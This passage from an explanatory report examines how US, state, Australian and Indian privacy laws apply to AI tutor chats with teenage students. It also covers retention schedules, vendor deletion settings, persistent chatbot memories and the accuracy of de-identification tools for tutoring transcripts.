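The other condition depends on the word "maintain", which courts have mostly interpreted by following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Owasso Independent School Dist. No. I-011 v. Falvo* (2002). Teachers in Owasso, Oklahoma, had students swap papers and mark each other's work, and some then asked students to call out the scores. Kristja Falvo, whose three children attended the district's schools, argued that this embarrassed them and disclosed their education records without her consent. The Supreme Court rejected her argument about the records, which a federal appeals court had accepted.

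The Court read "maintain" in its ordinary sense, to preserve or retain. The justices associated it with records kept in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a "permanent secure database". A student who marks a classmate's quiz holds it only "for a few moments". She also isn't acting for the school, because that phrase refers to its agents, such as teachers and administrators. FERPA also requires schools to log everyone who asks to see a student's records, which the justices thought made sense for a permanent file but would be absurd for every quiz. Education Week (2002) reported that Justice Kennedy was also concerned that treating homework and classwork as education records would place a heavy burden on teachers.

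The decision held only that FERPA doesn't cover a grade on a peer-marked paper before the teacher has recorded it. It left open whether the law protects work that students have handed in. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the suggestion that FERPA covers only centrally kept files. He pointed out that FERPA exempts notes that a teacher keeps to herself, and that this exemption would be unnecessary if the law never covered records outside a central file.

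Lower courts have since disagreed about whether emails, probably the closest parallel to chats, are education records. Ohio's Supreme Court decided in 2012 that emails at Ohio State University were education records, because the athletics department kept copies of everything and nobody could delete them. An Arizona court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2011 about a college where users could delete their emails at any time. The Department of Education acknowledged the disagreement in April 2025 but left it for a future regulation, according to Venzke.

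### Applying *Falvo* to three chats

*Falvo* was about paper quizzes, so applying it to an AI tutor is an inference that a school should check against the department's current guidance. The likely result depends on who keeps the chat.

If the tutor holds the conversation in the browser tab and nobody keeps a copy after the session, the chat probably isn't an education record. It resembles the quiz that a classmate held for a few moments. But if the software adds a new estimate to the student's learner profile, the school is maintaining that estimate much like a grade in a teacher's grade book. An alert to the safeguarding lead would also be a record, and any copy left in an error log or with the model provider might be one too.

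If the tutor provider stores the transcript under the student's account for the school, the transcript is probably an education record, because the provider is acting for the school and keeping the text in a secure database. In 2008 the Department of Education described companies that host schools' email as maintaining records for the schools, which supports this reading. The Arizona decision and Justice Kennedy's remarks about classwork support the opposite reading. A school that lets students delete their own chats could argue more strongly that FERPA doesn't cover the chats, so giving students more control could leave their parents with fewer rights.

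FERPA almost certainly doesn't cover a chat on a student's own consumer account, even if she uses it for homework, because the company is providing the service to her and not to the school. If she hands in a printout of the chat and the school files it, that copy might become an education record, but the company's copy would not.

Some data is hard to classify even when the school has bought the tutor. Venzke describes a gap for usage data, such as a student's login times and clicks. The software creates this data while the student works, so it doesn't come from an existing education record. Some schools have refused to show it to parents on the grounds that it isn't an education record.

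### How a tutor provider can receive the data

A school doesn't need a parent's consent to share education records with a "school official" who has a legitimate educational reason to see them. This can include a technology company if it meets three conditions:

- it performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees;
- the school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records;
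- it uses the information only for the purpose for which it received it, and doesn't pass it on without authorisation.

The exception probably covers a tutor that explains algebra and reports progress to the teacher, but it is much less likely to cover a provider that uses the transcripts to build a different product. The school needs the same restrictions to apply to the model provider.

FERPA doesn't require a written contract for this exception, although the Department of Education says that one can help a school show direct control. The law does little to limit what a school collects and sets no general retention period. An American school can therefore keep all 114 of a student's transcripts from the year and comply with FERPA, provided it handles access and disclosure properly, while a European school has to justify keeping them.

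### Parents' rights and weak enforcement

FERPA gives its rights to parents until the student turns 18 or starts college. Schools must give parents access to an education record within 45 days of a request. Parents can also challenge an inaccurate record and ask for a hearing. A 15-year-old has these rights only if her school chooses to grant them, whereas in Europe the rights belong to her.

If the school's transcripts are education records under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a student's father could ask to read what she told the tutor about him, so schools should explain this before students start using the tutor. FERPA requires the school to give him access only if he asks.

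A companion law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, covers surveys about sensitive subjects such as mental health and family income. Schools must generally tell parents about such surveys and let them opt their children out. Some surveys funded by the Department of Education require a parent's consent. A tutor isn't conducting a survey when it answers questions about factorising, but it might be if it begins each session by asking about the student's mood, especially if it records the answers in a standard form.

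Families can do little if a school breaks FERPA. The Supreme Court decided in another 2002 case, *Gonzaga University v. Doe*, that they can't sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can investigate and ultimately withhold federal money from a school with a "policy or practice" of violations. Venzke says the department has rarely, if ever, used this penalty, since it would take money from the students the law is meant to protect. The department can also seek cease-and-desist orders and compliance agreements, but a shortage of staff has long limited its enforcement.

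### State laws that cover 15-year-olds

State laws often give a 15-year-old more protection. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) took effect in 2016, and by Venzke's count nearly 30 states have passed laws of this kind. SOPIPA regulates companies directly, so it applies whether or not a chat is an education record. It covers online services designed, marketed and mainly used for school purposes, from kindergarten through high school.

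A tutor provider covered by SOPIPA can't sell students' information or use it for targeted advertising. It can profile a student only for school purposes, so it could build a learner profile but not a list of likely customers for exam courses. It must protect the data and delete it when the school asks. The law lets a provider use the information to develop and improve its own service, which is one of the uses most likely to cause legal problems in Europe. The law also excludes general-audience services, so it doesn't protect a student who does her homework with an ordinary chatbot.

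Another California law governs contracts between public school districts and technology companies. Its definition of pupil records includes information collected directly from a student through software that a teacher or another district employee assigned. This resolves most of the *Falvo* problem, because what a student types into an assigned tutor is covered even if it doesn't resemble a file kept in a cabinet. The contract must keep the records under the district's control and ban the company from using them for anything outside the contract. The company must also certify that it won't keep them after the contract ends. If the invented school were a public school in California, its provider couldn't keep a year's 114,000 transcripts for a future product.

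New York's Child Data Protection Act took effect in June 2025 and covers people under 18. It applies to online services aimed at minors and to other services that know a user is a minor. A company may process the personal data of users aged 13 to 17 only if the teenager gives informed consent or the processing is strictly necessary for one of a few listed purposes. These purposes include providing a service the teenager requested, fixing faults and protecting security.

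The list also includes internal business operations, which under the Act exclude marketing and research and development. A consumer tutor in New York could therefore keep a 15-year-old's chat while it answers her question, and keep her skill estimates if she asked for a revision plan. It would need her informed consent to use her chats to develop a new product. The consent request must be separate from other terms and make refusal the most prominent option. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

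New York has a separate law for schools, Education Law 2-d, which bans the sale of identifiable student data and its use for marketing. It also requires companies that receive such data to have a security and privacy plan.

### When memory turns a tutor into a "companion"

California and New York have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner. The laws were not written mainly for tutors, but both define companion chatbots in terms that refer to continuity between conversations, so a tutor with persistent memory is more likely to be covered.

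California's law, in effect since January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue, which they can't do under FERPA.

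New York's definition is more specific. A companion simulates a sustained human relationship by doing three things together: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A tutor that remembers a student's skill level in factorising arguably does the first but not the other two. A tutor that opens a session by asking how the student's mother is, and how the student is coping, comes much closer to doing all three.

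Both laws exempt some business products, such as customer service bots, but neither has an exemption specifically for tutors. A provider could argue that a tool for learning maths isn't meant to meet social needs or simulate a relationship. This would be easier to argue if the tutor didn't remember personal remarks. Other states use different definitions and exemptions, so a provider has to check the current law wherever it sells.

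### The FTC's cases against Edmodo and Illuminate

The FTC enforces COPPA, which protects children under 13, and can also act against education companies for unfair or deceptive business practices whatever the customer's age. Its cases against two school technology companies show how much the choice of power matters.

Edmodo ran an online platform where teachers could set work and exchange messages with students. In 2023, the FTC accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without valid consent and using the data for advertising. Edmodo had left schools to obtain parents' consent without properly explaining what this involved. It had also kept children's data indefinitely until at least 2020, when it adopted a policy of deleting the data after two years. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo also had to delete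 any models or algorithms it had built with data collected from children without proper consent. The FTC brought the retention claim under COPPA, which covers only children under 13, so the claim couldn't have protected a 15-year-old.

The case against Illuminate Education, which supplied software for tracking students' progress, had no such age limit. The FTC announced it in December 2025, four years after a hacker accessed the data of more than 10 million students using the login details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. According to the FTC, Illuminate had promised to protect student data but failed to take reasonable security measures, and it took nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach. The proposed order required the company to delete data it no longer needed and to publish and follow a retention schedule.

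California, Connecticut and New York had settled with Illuminate a month earlier, for $5.1 million in total. Connecticut described its settlement as the first enforcement of its student data privacy law.

The Illuminate case gives schools a reason to get retention promises in writing. If a tutor provider promises schools that it will delete transcripts after 30 days but keeps them for years, the FTC can treat that as deception even though every student is over 13. If the provider makes no promise, the FTC has to show that keeping the chats was unfair, which is usually harder.

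### Extending COPPA to teenagers

The two chambers of Congress have passed different bills that would bring 14- to 16-year-olds under COPPA. The U.S. Senate unanimously passed the *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act* (2026), usually called COPPA 2.0, on 5 March. The House of Representatives put its own version into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

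Zweifel-Keegan and Hales (2026), in *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0")*, compare the two texts with the current law. The main differences for an AI tutor are:

| | COPPA now | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent must consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Teenager can consent | Not covered | 13 to 16 | 14 to 17 |
| When a general-audience service is covered | It actually knows that a user is a child | It knows a user's age group, or the circumstances imply that it does | It knows or should have known a user's age group |
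| Advertising based on a teenager's data | Not covered | Banned | Banned |
| Retention of a teenager's data | Not covered | No longer than reasonably necessary for the service she requested | The same |

Both bills would treat students aged 14 to 16 as teenagers, who would give their own consent and could ask to see, correct or delete their data. The bills differ more for 13-year-olds, who could consent for themselves only under the Senate version, and for 17-year-olds, whom only the House version would cover.

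The retention limit would be the biggest change for consumer tutors. A company would find it hard to justify keeping a transcript of one evening's homework help until summer, but it could reasonably argue for keeping dated skill estimates if the student had signed up for a year of revision. Both bills allow longer retention where another law requires or specifically authorises it.

The bills would treat a persistent identifier as personal information if it could be used to recognise a teenager over time and across services. They exempt identifiers that a company uses only to run, secure or personalise its own service. An AI tutor's provider could therefore use an account number to restore a student's place in a course, but not to build an advertising profile.

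Both bills keep COPPA's exemption for most non-profit organisations, so they might not cover a tutor run by a charity. They also deal separately with data protection in schools, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection* (2026) reports that the House text moved closer to the Senate's on this point. A school would have to check the final wording before deciding whether students need to consent to a tutor it has assigned.

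Two summaries of the House bill differ on data sent abroad. Pillsbury says a company would have to give notice before storing or transferring a minor's data outside the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum says the House removed the restrictions on international transfers. A provider whose model runs on foreign servers shouldn't rely on either summary.

The KIDS Act also has rules for chatbots whose providers know or should know that a user is a minor. The chatbot must make clear that it is AI, give crisis information when the user raises suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It also must not claim to be a licensed professional. American public schools generally require teachers to hold a licence, so an AI tutor would be unwise to introduce itself as a qualified teacher.

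States could keep laws that give minors more protection than the KIDS Act. A provider in New York would still have to follow the state's stricter limits on product development.

### A Senate bill that would limit memory directly

A third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would have a much larger effect than the other two on the choice between memory and no memory. Senator Ed Markey's proposed amended text would stop a chatbot from using personal data to shape its replies to a known minor unless the data came from the current "session" and was still in the text the model could process.

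Under the bill, a "session" can span several conversations. It starts with the minor's first message and ends 12 hours after her latest one or three days after the session began, whichever is sooner. Messages from the chatbot don't extend it.

Suppose a student uses the tutor at seven in the evening on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. Every gap is longer than 12 hours, so the tutor would have to start afresh each time. If she stopped at ten on Monday night and returned at eight the next morning, it could continue the conversation. A parent could choose longer limits, up to 30 days overall, but the company couldn't require them as a condition of using the tutor or turn them on by default. At three uses a week, 30 days would cover about 13 conversations.

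The same limit would apply to a learner profile, because the bill's definition of personal data includes inferences about a person. An estimate from October that a student has a 40% chance of having mastered factorising couldn't influence the questions the tutor gives her in March, even if her parents agreed. The bill would also ban "profiling", which it defines as classifying a user's personality or behaviour. This ban would probably cover a note that she lacks confidence, but not an estimate of her algebra skills.

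The bill could also prohibit teacher dashboards. Under it, a company could only use what a minor types to produce replies or to find and address risks of harm. Read literally, this would prevent the software from showing a teacher which topics a student got wrong, so providers could offer a dashboard only if the bill exempted school tools.

Supporters of the bill are mainly concerned about emotional dependence. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argues that the bill would stop companies from building an open-ended memory of a child's conversations and drawing on the child's fears and insecurities. Research on chatbot memory gives this concern some support, because assistants with memory led simulated users to reveal more about themselves. But the concern is a weak argument against storing a list of skill estimates without personal remarks. A narrower rule could ban the reuse of personal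 disclosures and still let a tutor remember that a student needs more practice with fractions.

### Where the federal bills stand

None of the three bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. The House never voted on the Senate's separate COPPA 2.0 bill, which LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists as "held at the desk" from 16 March. Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that the House's package met opposition in the Senate, mostly because it has no "duty of care", a legal duty on online platforms to prevent certain harms to minors.

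The Senate's commerce committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act in August, along with the Kids Online Safety Act, which contains the duty of care. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026) lists four further amendments to the privacy bill, so its wording may keep changing. Hagen reported that the House and Senate still had to settle their differences over online safety (*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

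The Record reported before November's elections that the Kids Online Safety Act might advance in the final weeks of this Congress. Bills that haven't passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. A school signing a contract now should rely on current state law and ask the provider to accept the retention limit voluntarily.

### Australia and India

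Australia has chosen a higher age limit than the United States. A 2024 law requires its privacy regulator to register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The code must cover social media and many other online services that people under 18 are likely to use, so it could apply to a consumer tutor for 15-year-olds. It will set out how these services must apply Australia's existing privacy principles to children. Public schools mostly come under state privacy laws instead, so a provider may have to follow one set of rules for students who sign up at home and another for those who use the tutor under a school contract.

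India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires a parent's verifiable consent to use the data of anyone under 18. A 17-year-old who could sign up for a tutor alone in Britain would need a parent's consent in India. The Act also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them.

The rules published in November 2025 exempt educational institutions from the consent requirement and the tracking ban when they monitor students for educational activities or safety. A school could therefore probably use a learner profile to plan a student's revision without her parents' consent, but a company offering the same profile directly to her could not. The main duties are due to take effect in May 2027.

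## Setting how long each record is kept

Nobody can check a promise to delete student data "when it is no longer needed", because it doesn't specify a record or a date. A retention schedule specifies both in a table. Each row lists a record, why the school keeps it, the event that starts the retention period, how long the period lasts and who then deletes the record. The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires the school to justify each period but lets it choose the length.

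The event that starts a retention period can matter as much as the period's length. Under Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, the period for a conversation with Gemini, Google's chatbot, starts at the last message, and the whole conversation is deleted when the period ends. If a student uses one conversation for all her maths homework from September to June, a 30-day rule will keep her September remarks until July. AI School, a platform for schools, instead sets an expiry date when it stores a chat, so a chat from 18 April with a three-month limit expires on 18 July. This date is easier to predict, but a school that later shortens the limit should check whether the change affects chats that already have an expiry date.

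### A schedule for the invented school

The schedule below is an example that a school would have to adapt to its contracts and the law that applies to it. It assumes that students sign in through the school's gateway, which gives each session a new code, and that the maths department uses a learner profile. It also assumes that the school stores transcripts briefly so that staff can look into complaints and safety alerts. A school that kept conversations only in the browser tab would have no transcripts to list.

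| Record | Purpose | Clock starts | Period | Who deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation state | Produce the next reply | Student's latest message | 1 hour | Tutor provider |
| Transcript | Look into complaints and alerts | End of session | 30 days | Tutor provider |
| Gateway entry linking a code to a name | Find the student behind an alert or request | End of session | 30 days | School's IT staff |
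| Skill estimate in the learner profile | Choose revision questions | Last practice of that skill | 12 months, or the end of the course if sooner | School's IT staff |
| Safety alert: tutor provider's copy | Deliver the alert | Safeguarding lead confirms receipt | 7 days | Tutor provider |
| Safety alert: dismissed | Notice repeated concerns | Safeguarding lead's decision | Until the end of the school year | Safeguarding lead |
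| Safety alert: acted on | Protect the student | Entry in her child protection file | Same as the rest of the file | Safeguarding lead |
| Usage figures for each student | Enforce weekly limits | End of the month | 30 days | School's IT staff |
| Usage totals for the school | Decide whether to renew the contract | End of the school year | 3 years | School business manager |
| Error logs without message text | Trace faults | Entry written | 14 days | Tutor provider |
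| Model provider's logs | Detect abuse | Request received | None, except for flagged sessions | Model provider |
| Backups | Recover from a failure | Backup made | 35 days | Tutor provider |

Keeping the conversation state for an hour lets a student eat dinner and come back to the same problem. A five-minute limit would cut her off while she worked something out on paper. If the state lasted overnight, the next person to use a shared family computer might be able to reopen the conversation.

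Thirty days gives a parent time to hear about an upsetting reply during the half-term holiday and write to the school afterwards. A week might be too short. Keeping transcripts for a year would let a teacher see how a student's working had changed, but no known trial shows that students learn more as a result, and the school would hold up to 114 sessions per student instead of about 13. The gateway entry is kept as long as the transcript because staff need both to investigate a complaint. If a student asks for a copy of her chats, or a parent complains, the school should pause deletion of only the relevant transcripts and set a date to review the pause.

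Deleting skill estimates every term would erase October's results before spring revision begins. But after a year without practice, an estimate is a poor guide to what the student still knows, and the tutor could replace it by asking a couple of questions. The tutor no longer needs the estimates to schedule practice once the course ends.

Safety alerts need several rows in the retention schedule because the people who hold them have different reasons for keeping them. The tutor provider needs its copy only until the school has received the alert. The provider keeps it for seven days after the safeguarding lead confirms receipt, which allows time for a correction or a second attempt. Keeping it much longer would give a software company a list of distressed teenagers. If the safeguarding lead doesn't confirm receipt, the seven days don't begin and the provider has to follow up with the school.

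A single dismissed alert might have been triggered by a song lyric, but three in two months might point to a real problem, so deleting each one immediately could hide a pattern. Keeping them until the student leaves, however, could let a joke she made at 14 affect how staff treat her at 16. An alert that leads to action belongs in the student's child protection file, which many English schools keep until she turns 25. It should be deleted with the rest of the file, because deleting it earlier would leave a gap in her history and keeping it longer would serve no further purpose. The safeguarding lead should copy only the relevant exchange into the file, not the whole tutoring session.

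The school has to keep each student's usage figures long enough for the student to query a usage limit. After that, the figures mainly show how often the student studied late at night. Totals are much less sensitive if the school leaves out small groups. If the school kept totals for only one year, the business manager would have nothing to compare them with before renewing the contract, but totals more than three years old would probably describe a very different product.

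Half-term lasts nine days including weekends, so error log entries kept for only seven days could be deleted before anyone reported a fault. Keeping them for 90 days would help with a few rare faults, but it would also mean holding session codes and network addresses for longer. The schedule's entry for the model provider is based on a zero-retention agreement, because the provider's standard 30-day retention wouldn't benefit the school. Flagged sessions are an exception. Anthropic, for example, can keep them for up to two years, and the school can't shorten that period. Listing the exception in the schedule stops staff from promising parents that no copy exists.

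Backups kept for only a week would be useless if the database failed at the start of the Christmas holiday and nobody noticed until January. But keeping them for a year would leave records in the backups for a year after the tutor provider had deleted them elsewhere.

### How many transcripts exist at once

The school produces 3,000 transcripts a week, or about 429 a day. With 30-day retention, the number in the live database during term settles at:

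30 × 3,000 / 7 ≈ 12,900

A thief who copied the database would get those transcripts and none from the previous term. If the tutor provider kept everything for six years, the thief would get 684,000 transcripts, assuming the 38-week year used in the earlier examples, or 702,000 assuming 39 teaching weeks. Either total is more than 50 times as many as the thief would get under the shorter retention period, and most of the transcripts would belong to students who had already left.

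Six years is a realistic period because it is the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England and Wales. Century's *Privacy Policy Update May 2026* (2026) sets six years for the data that Century, a British learning platform, holds as a controller. But Century holds almost all of its student data as a processor, and deletes that data six months after the school's subscription ends.

Backups extend how long every record is kept. Suppose the tutor provider deletes a chat on day 30. The last backup containing the chat is made shortly before the deletion and kept for 35 days, so a copy survives until about day 65. At 3,000 transcripts a week, the provider therefore holds about 27,900 transcripts during term, counting backups (65 × 3,000 / 7). If a student asks the school to erase a chat the day after she wrote it, the backup copy lasts until about day 36.

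Restoring a backup also brings back deleted chats. To prevent this, the tutor provider can keep a list of the codes for deleted sessions and delete those sessions again before the restored database goes live. The provider has to keep this list for longer than it keeps any backup.

### What current products let a school set

Schools can't always get the retention period they want, because some companies set their own. Khan Academy, an American non-profit, keeps conversations with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in the chat history for up to 365 days after they end. After that it "may delete" them, but doesn't promise to. It may keep conversations that its software flags for moderation, or that users submit as feedback, for up to two years. Copies in its research databases can remain until two years after the study ends. A school can ask for earlier deletion.

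A school's administrator can set Google's Gemini app to delete conversations after 3, 18 or 36 months. The default is 18 months. Even with history turned off, new chats stay in the account for up to 72 hours. The University of Maine System's *Google Gemini Chat Deletion and Retention* says that the system keeps chats for the default 18 months and that users can't delete them individually. Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for studying uploaded documents, keeps the documents after a session but not the prompts or replies.

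Schools that also use Vault, Google's tool for keeping and searching an organisation's records, can choose any period from one day to 36,500 days (almost a century). Vault's rules override the other settings. If a student deletes a chat that a Vault rule covers, the student no longer sees it but the school still has it. When the period ends, Google needs at least another 30 days to remove the chat from all its systems.

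Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, includes a study tool for students aged 13 and over. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent*, the data stays in the school's own part of Microsoft's cloud, under the school's policies. Administrators can set how long Copilot chats are kept, but deletion happens in stages. With a one-day retention period, deleting a chat can take 16 days: one day for the period itself, up to seven for the software to find the chat, at least one in a hidden folder, and up to seven more for permanent deletion. With a 30-day period, it could take about 45 days.

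CodeAI, the non-profit behind the code.org courses, deletes students' chats from its production databases after 90 days and removes them from teachers' screens at the same time. It currently keeps teachers' own chats indefinitely.

| Product | How long it keeps student chats | Who controls the period |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Up to 365 days in the chat history; longer for flagged chats, feedback and research | Khan Academy, though the school can request earlier deletion |
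| Gemini app | 3, 18 or 36 months, or any number of days with Vault | School's administrator |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The period in the school's policy, plus up to about 15 days | School's administrator |
| CodeAI's AI Chat Lab | 90 days | CodeAI |

The invented school could set its 30-day rule in Copilot, or in Gemini with Vault, but not in ChatGPT's workspaces for organisations. OpenAI lets education customers keep chats indefinitely or for a fixed time, but its entry in Slack's app directory lists a minimum of 90 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files a student saves separately follow the workspace's policy, and she has to delete the saved copy as well as the chat.

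Some companies set no fixed retention period while the contract runs. Under its *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy*, MagicSchool keeps personal information for as long as the company needs it for the task in hand. When the contract ends, MagicSchool will delete or return student data within 60 days if the school tells it to, and will certify the deletion in writing on request. A school that renewed every year could accumulate transcripts for a student's whole time there, so it should write a shorter period into the contract. In the United States, the FTC could also enforce the company's promise to keep to that period.

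### Memories that outlast the chat

Deleting a transcript may not delete the information the product has saved from it. Microsoft states that when a user deletes a Copilot chat, any "saved memories" from it remain until the user deletes them separately. The school's retention policy doesn't apply to these memories either, even if it deletes chats after three months. Administrators can turn the feature off for everyone, which stops Copilot from using saved memories but doesn't erase them. To erase them, an administrator has to search for and delete them with other tools.

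Copilot also infers details from the chat history, which disappear within seven days after the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them. In August, Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026) announced a setting, planned for release in September, that would keep old versions of memories for investigations. A school that turns it on may keep a remark that the student thinks she has deleted.

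Khan Academy separates chats from what it calls "User Insights", which include chat summaries and a list of the student's interests. It may keep these insights until someone deletes the student's account. It can close accounts after two years without activity, but it treats every account in a current school subscription as active. A summary made when a student is 14 could therefore still exist when they are 16, a year or more after the chat itself was deleted. For this reason, a retention schedule needs a separate row for every record the software derives from a chat.

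Information can persist after a user asks a chatbot to forget it or deletes the message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In one conversation, the user mentioned living in Paris, and later replies still revealed the location after that message and the chatbot's acknowledgement were deleted.

Ohrimenko's solution, the DeLLM system, records which earlier messages the model received when it wrote each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM uses these records to delete every reply that drew on it, every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. It also gives the model at most the five most relevant past messages, so that one deletion doesn't erase the entire history.

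To test DeLLM, Ohrimenko used 100 invented people who each told the model ten facts and then asked it to forget one. With ordinary memory, two small OpenAI models still correctly answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about the fact they had been asked to forget. With DeLLM they answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% they got right with no memory, and they still answered essentially all the questions about the other facts. In a longer test with ordinary memory, asking one model to forget facts raised its score on them from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the request itself repeated the information and moved it closer to the question.

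A simpler method is to search for messages with a similar meaning and delete them. In a smaller test with 20 of the invented people, this worked as well as DeLLM only when the search was very broad. The model could then answer only 25.8% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

For an AI tutor, DeLLM's rule would often mean deleting most of a session. Because the tutor resends the whole conversation each time, every later reply depends on the student's first message. Deleting the entire session is simpler and loses little. The rule is more useful for summaries. If the software records which sessions each summary came from, it can rewrite the summary without the deleted session. The school should also insist that deleted messages be erased from storage, because Ohrimenko's definition allows the software to keep a message there as long as it is hidden from the model.

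DeLLM can't detect links that the student creates herself. If she deletes "my mum is ill" but has also written "I'm at the hospital again tonight", the software has no record that the two are connected.

Removing information from a model's weights, known as machine unlearning, is a different and harder problem. The reliable method is to retrain all or part of the model without the data, which is expensive, and researchers have sometimes recovered data that cheaper methods were supposed to remove. A school avoids this problem by not allowing anyone to train models on its chats.

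Learner profiles have a small version of the same problem. If a student's brother answered three questions on her account and the software has discarded the answers, it can't remove their effect from its estimate of her skill. The tutor can instead reset that estimate and ask her a couple of new questions.

### Removing names instead of deleting chats

A tutor provider may offer to de-identify transcripts and keep them. De-identification software looks for personal details such as names, schools and phone numbers, and blanks them out or replaces them. Its recall is the share of real personal details that it finds, and the details it misses can expose students. Its precision is the share of its removals that were correct, and incorrect removals make the transcripts less useful for research.

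Precision is particularly difficult in maths because so much of the conversation consists of numbers. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 sessions from an American platform that had already removed personal details with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. The platform's software had apparently mistaken the end of a long decimal for a driving licence number, and the 180 in "180/pi" for a course number. Of the 4,648 messages it had altered, 65% contained a mistaken removal. It had also missed 159 names, partly because of how students typed. In examples that Zhou and colleagues wrote to show the problem, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

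Zhou and colleagues then compared several tools on the transcripts, after filling in the missing details with invented ones. Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 pieces of text as dates, although the transcripts contained only a handful of real dates. Large language models made far fewer false removals, especially when the researchers told them which messages were about maths, but they still missed about a quarter of the personal details.

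Names are ambiguous too, since "Riemann" could be a student or the mathematician behind Riemann sums. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, remove personal information in two steps. Two small models and a set of rules first mark anything that might be personal, and a larger model then uses the surrounding conversation to classify each item as one to remove or keep. Everything runs on one powerful laptop, so no transcript has to go to another company. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, used two small models to prepare 4,654 maths tutoring transcripts for public release.

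| Test | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Presidio | 75% | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, told which messages were maths | 76% | 89% |
| Zhang and colleagues, short sessions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues, short sessions | Two-step local system | 98% | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues, long sessions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 98% |
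| Zhang and colleagues, long sessions | Two-step local system | 98% | 95% |
| Kizilcec and colleagues | Two small models | 98% | 91% |

The 98% figures probably overstate what a school would get. Zhang and colleagues trained their system on transcripts from the same two platforms they tested it on, and counted a name as found if the software caught any part of it. In sessions chosen because they contained both students' names and names from maths problems, recall fell to 89% on one platform and 95% on the other. The result from Kizilcec and colleagues doesn't independently confirm Zhang's, because their test set appears to be the same 100 long sessions. Those sessions were about 13 times as long as the transcripts they released, so the error rate in the released data could be different.

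Even 99% recall would leave about 1,600 names a year in the invented school's transcripts. The transcripts that Zhou and colleagues studied contain about 1.4 names per session, and at that rate the school's 114,000 sessions a year would contain about 162,000 names. Missing 2.3% of them, as Kizilcec and colleagues did, would leave about 3,700. Chats with an AI tutor might contain fewer names, because human tutors greet students by name, but students will still mention friends, teachers and relatives.

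The result is worse if each student's transcripts can be linked. Suppose each student keeps one code all year, and the 114 sessions under that code contain about 162 names. If the software has a 99% chance of catching each name, its chance of catching them all is 0.99¹⁶², or about 20%. About 800 of the 1,000 students would then have at least one missed name in their records. If a missed name were the student's own, it would identify all 114 sessions. In practice, misses would probably cluster in certain students' records, because a student who never uses capital letters gives the software the same difficulty every time.

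Kizilcec and colleagues reduce this risk by replacing names with invented ones instead of blanks. A reader who sees "Olivia" can't tell whether the software missed a real name or inserted a false one. The method protects students less against someone who has the school's register and can check which names belong to real students.

None of these tools would remove "my mum is ill", and the maths teacher in the earlier example identified a student from a transcript with no name. De-identification is therefore a useful extra precaution for a small sample the school has good reason to keep, such as 200 transcripts for checking the quality of the tutor's explanations. A member of staff who spent five minutes on each could read all 200 in about 17 hours and remove what the software missed. Checking a full year's transcripts would take 9,500 hours, so the school should delete the rest on schedule.

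### When a court or a buyer overrides the schedule

The education blogger mguhlin, in *What Happens to Deleted AI Chats?*, points out that a court order can override a company's deletion policy without any notice to the user. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve, as evidence, chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but the company continued to hold some data from the months before.

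If a student using a free ChatGPT account for homework deleted a conversation that summer, OpenAI may therefore still have kept it. The same could have happened to students using a tutor built on OpenAI's API under the standard terms, even if the school and the tutor provider deleted their own copies on time. Students whose tutors used zero retention were protected because OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve. A school should ask its tutor provider to tell it promptly about any order that stops a deletion, unless the law forbids this, and to resume deleting when the order ends.

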